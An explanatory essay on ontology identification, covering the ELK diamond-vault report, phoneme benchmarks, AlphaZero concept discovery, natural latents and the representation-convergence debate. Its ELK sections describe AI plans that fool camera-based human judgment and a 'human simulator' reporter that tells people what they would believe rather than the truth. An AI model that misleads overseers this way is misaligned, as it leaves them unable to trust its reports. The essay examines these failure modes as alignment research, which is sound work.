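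De Blanc's solution is a mapping from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that the old goal can be used to score new states. In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five positions. A program searched for mappings between the models under which each would predict the same movements and observations as the other. This was the best result from ten runs:

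| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Under this mapping, only the fifth position satisfies the goal, as a person would expect. The program found the mapping by comparing the structure of the two models, without the labels that a many-to-one mapping needs. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

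*Ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who want an AI to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the AI's model, every carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of its bonds, so a short program can count the diamond. Then the AI learns nuclear physics, and its new model has protons and neutrons but no type-6 objects. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and keep pursuing the same goal. The article calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has proposed a general formula for it.

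Even with a formula, someone would have to decide borderline cases. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same kinds of bonds, and whether it counts depends on why the programmers wanted diamond. Linguists similarly have to decide whether a long vowel is a separate phoneme.

According to the article, the problem will probably arise well before an AI discovers new physics, because the AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A feature dictionary made for the old activations might then stop working.

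### Two ways to give the right answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out plans that lead to such videos. One such plan might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the predictor forecasts the video correctly in these cases, its calculations must somehow reflect the trick.

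Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second network, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal values to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the answers for situations simple enough to be sure about. At least two kinds of reporter could learn to give these answers:

- **The direct translator** finds the predictor's variables for what is at each point in the room, works out from them where the diamond is, and answers accordingly.
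- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as the answer.

In an invented example, the human labels are correct for 1,000 videos, but in another 50 a thief has left a fake so good that the labellers say the real diamond is there.

| Reporter | Agrees with labels, 1,000 ordinary videos | Agrees with labels, 50 videos with a fake | Score against the labels | Score against the truth |
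|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 | 0 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 95.2% |

The two reporters give identical answers on the ordinary videos, so no measure of agreement with the labels, whether purity, PNMI, F1 or correlation, can distinguish them there. Adding the videos with wrong labels makes the human simulator look better.

To tell the reporters apart, researchers need cases in which a person would be wrong but someone knows the truth. They could swap the diamond, keep a record, and show the video to labellers who don't know about the swap. This would expose a simple human simulator, but only for tricks the researchers can carry out. If they trained on these cases, the reporter might learn to simulate a better-informed person, who could still miss a more sophisticated trick. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of ways to improve the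 labels and find a counterexample to each.

They also consider penalising reporters for complexity. This might favour a translator, which only has to locate the relevant concepts, over a human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people reason. But if the predictor is large and unfamiliar enough, locating "diamond" in it could be more complicated than simulating a person. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. A reporter could get this reward without translating that state, by using it as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

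These counterexamples are worst-case arguments, so they don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They are unsure whether this case is 5% or 50% of the remaining problem.

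Phoneme benchmarks have a mild version of the same weakness, because their labels include a /t/ in "last year" even if the speaker drops it. One feature might respond to the sound of a /t/, and another might respond wherever the word normally has one, which a network such as HuBERT could work out from the surrounding speech. The two could score the same on carefully read speech, but the second would score higher on casual speech because the labels follow the dictionary pronunciation.

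Someone can separate these two features by listening to the recordings and marking where speakers actually pronounce a t, but with the diamond, Christiano and colleagues are worried about cases that nobody can check. The second feature is also right in a sense, since many linguists would say that "last" contains the phoneme /t/ even when a speaker omits it, whereas no one would say that a stolen diamond is still in the vault.

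### A dictionary that works in one direction

Christiano and colleagues compare the direct translator to a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. A many-to-one mapping is such a dictionary. In the earlier example with 100 frames, units u1 and u2 both stand for /a/, and a person who writes /a/ whenever either occurs is right in 48 of 50 frames.

This direction is enough for some purposes. To evaluate its goal, De Blanc's agent needs only the mapping from new positions to old ones. A monitor for signs of deception could also use a many-to-one dictionary, as long as absorption hasn't left gaps in the features.

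The dictionary is much less useful for finding a phoneme's unit. In the same example, predicting the unit from the phoneme is harder than the reverse. Someone who wants to make a network represent /a/ would have to choose between u1 and u2 without knowing how they differ or whether later layers depend on the difference.

Merging units can also hide the distinction that matters most. Suppose people label 1,000 pictures "diamond", but ten of them show convincing fakes. If the network has one unit for the real diamonds and another for the fakes, both units have a phone purity of 1, because all their pictures are labelled "diamond". The many-to-one rule therefore matches both units to "diamond", even though the network has correctly separated the real diamonds from the fakes. A one-to-one rule would leave one unit unmatched, which would at least give a researcher a reason to look at it.

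### Dictionary entries that change with the data

A dictionary entry records what usually occurred with a unit in one collection of data. In the 100 frames, u2 covers 18 of the 50 /a/ frames and 2 of the 30 /i/ frames, so its entry is /a/. Another recording might have 5 frames of /a/ and 75 of /i/. If u2 responds to the same share of each phoneme as before, it will cover about two frames of /a/ and five of /i/, and its entry should change to /i/ even though the network hasn't changed.

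Real differences between datasets are seldom this extreme, but they matter. HuBERT's ABX error doubled from read to casual speech. Reviewing earlier work in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) note that probing for a concept with different datasets may give inconsistent results. Editing one attribute of a picture, as Klotz and colleagues did, can reveal some features that match a label only by coincidence.

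In the vault, the AI itself causes the change in data. People label situations they understand, and the AI then searches for plans that lead to good-looking videos, including plans unlike anything people have labelled. If the dictionary has a mistake that makes bad outcomes look good, the search will tend to find it. This doesn't happen in a speech benchmark, because the speakers aren't choosing words to get a good score.

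### Concepts that are not on the list

A fixed list of human concepts can leave some out. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for missing categories in ELMo and BERT, two early language models. It trained a classifier that had to sort examples into subclasses of its own before answering a yes-or-no question about language. Some of the subclasses resembled familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others separated large numbers from small ones, a distinction that people understand easily but the standard labels don't make.

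Finding a concept that human experts don't already have is harder. Chess is a good place to look, because people have studied it for centuries and programs now play far better than any person. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that such a comparison would miss because humans don't have them.

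Researchers began with evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something grandmasters' games do not. They fed 17,184 positions into AlphaZero's network and measured the rank of the activations, the number of independent directions they span. In one late layer, the rank was 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's own games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. In the layer that helps choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. Two layers in between showed little or no difference.

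To extract a concept, they used AlphaZero's search, which explores many possible continuations of a position. They compared the best continuation with a worse one and looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ, at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations at step t of the better and the worse continuation. Of the vectors that met these conditions, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it learned late in training.

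Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than those from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

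Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
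|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which made a later queen sacrifice work that would otherwise have lost.

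The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but treating each concept as one observation, the standard error calculated from the published counts is at least 0.3. The improvement would still be more than twice the standard error. A bigger concern is that the new puzzles may have been easier, or that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general. The AI students had a comparison group that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. A similar comparison group of strong human players would help to answer this objection. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

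It is also uncertain how new the concepts are. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess. Their novelty filter compares games, so it could accept an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play. And because they kept only concepts that another AI could learn, the study can't show how many other concepts people would be unable to learn.

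Even so, the experiment is a useful alternative to scoring features against a list. If someone had scored these vectors against named chess concepts, a poor match could have meant that the vectors were either meaningless or not yet named. Teaching the vectors to people and then testing those people on new positions can show which is true without a label.

### The case for shared concepts

Ontology identification should be much easier if many kinds of learner arrive at the same concepts. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that most high-level human concepts are natural in this sense. The physical world contains subsystems whose effects on distant things depend only on a short summary of their details. On this view, the summaries are the objects and categories that people recognise, and a wide range of AI designs should learn similar ones.

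Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version. A latent is a variable in someone's model that they don't observe directly, such as temperature in a model of a gas. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ give no further information about each other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

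The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any moderately large region of the gas is enough to estimate it, and once it is known, the exact motions in one region give almost no information about those in a distant region.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has latents that meet the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latents determine it, whatever his latents are. This is because everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's latents, and Alice's latent is something they have in common, since it can be read from either part. Conversely, a latent that every possible Bob can recover must be readable from each part alone, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent.

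The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one of the paper's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records which side came up more often in each. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, since seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side.

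In terms of the speech scores, the theorem guarantees homogeneity but not completeness. Alice's latents can be recovered from Bob's, but the reverse may not hold unless Bob's are natural too. The theorem also establishes only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Alice and Bob would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. A reporter could therefore still learn to simulate a person.

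Speech shows how one of the two conditions can hold without the other. A listener can usually identify a vowel from either half of it, so the vowel is close to redundant. But the two halves also share the speaker's voice and pitch, so knowing the vowel doesn't make them independent. A model that accounts for everything they share must represent the vowel, voice and pitch together. According to the theorem, the model's latents would determine the vowel, but not vice versa. Speech researchers find this many-to-one pattern, although real units fall well short of determining the phoneme.

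### Do different networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, a related claim that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality.

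One way to measure how similar a vision model's representations are to a language model's is to use pictures with captions. For each picture, a researcher finds the ten pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, then finds the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to the picture's caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarities among all the items at once.

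Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. This happens partly because longer activation vectors raise CKA by chance. It also happens because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

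To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, recalculated the score many times, and found a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

so a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. When the reported score was the maximum over layers, they also took the maximum for each shuffle.

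Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours as they become more capable, but they found little evidence that the overall arrangement converges. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

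Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove the trend in CKA, so the overall arrangements might still be converging. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, since one uses which items are neighbours and the other uses distances. The agreement between neighbours is therefore well supported, but the larger claim about convergence remains open.

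Neither result shows that the networks have the same concepts. Two networks can agree on which recordings sound most alike and still draw the boundary between two categories in different places. Similarly, in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, models learned to distinguish a language's sounds without forming anything like phonemes. As with the embedding models, some of the agreement may also come from the people who produced the data, in this case those who took the photographs and wrote the captions.

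*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar representations don't establish a single underlying reality without an account of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another. For example, a feature that is active for both diamonds and good fakes might represent "diamond" or "diamond or good fake". Comparing it with an identical feature in another network wouldn't show which.

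### The case against shared concepts

A sceptical commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* argues that languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from one another, so we might expect their concepts to differ more too.

Successful prediction doesn't guarantee that learners agree either, because two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell start from this point, which they credit to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. For example, the analyses of Chengdu with 19 and 46 phonemes describe the same words. Natural latents would limit how much the structures can differ, but they don't always exist. An exact natural latent requires a quantity that can be calculated from either part alone and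 that accounts for everything the parts have in common. The vowel fails this test, and many categories that matter to people may fail it too.

Christiano and colleagues describe several ways in which an AI's concepts could differ from human ones. An AI might model the world as atoms, where people think of solid objects. It might predict the course of a society using high-level principles that don't involve what individuals believe or want. They worry most about messy differences, where much of the AI's calculation doesn't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They think systems may become harder to understand as they pass human ability.

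There is some evidence of this in chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. But the deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect, or may have discarded them after using them to choose a move. A drop in the last layers can also have an ordinary cause, as it probably did in first-round HuBERT.

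The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes because they faced similar pressures, although their ancestors were very different. Learners might likewise arrive at the same abstractions when their environments and training pressures are similar. Such agreement could be real and useful, but a change in the network's design or training might end it.

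### Predictions that speech can test

Speech is relevant to some of these claims because people who speak different languages have the same kinds of ears, mouths and brains but sort sounds into different categories.

| Claim | Prediction for speech | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a signal requires information about human categories | Units reveal the phoneme | In DiscoPhon, 256 units removed between half and two thirds of the uncertainty |
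| Each human category has its own counterpart in the model | One unit per phoneme | Every DiscoPhon baseline had a one-to-one phone error rate above 100% |
| Learners settle on the same categories whatever their experience | Languages divide sounds in the same way | Thai separates two p sounds that English groups together |
| Learners with the same experience develop similar distinctions | Models trained on a language distinguish its sounds better | Models trained on English distinguished r from l better than models trained on Japanese |

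The third row is evidence against a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which the physical world alone determines the categories. But phonemes are conventions of a community, and Wentworth's argument is mainly about physical things such as trees, which exist whether or not anyone names them. The properties underlying phonemes, such as voicing and lip rounding, are better candidates for natural abstractions. They transferred well to new languages in the MauBERT experiment, although that network had learned them from labels.

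The fourth row fits the middle position, since learners became more alike when they heard the same language. A language model trained on human writing has a lot of experience in common with people, so we might expect it to share many of their categories. AlphaZero had only the rules of chess in common with human players, yet it developed many of their concepts, along with some that were new to grandmasters, who learned them from it.
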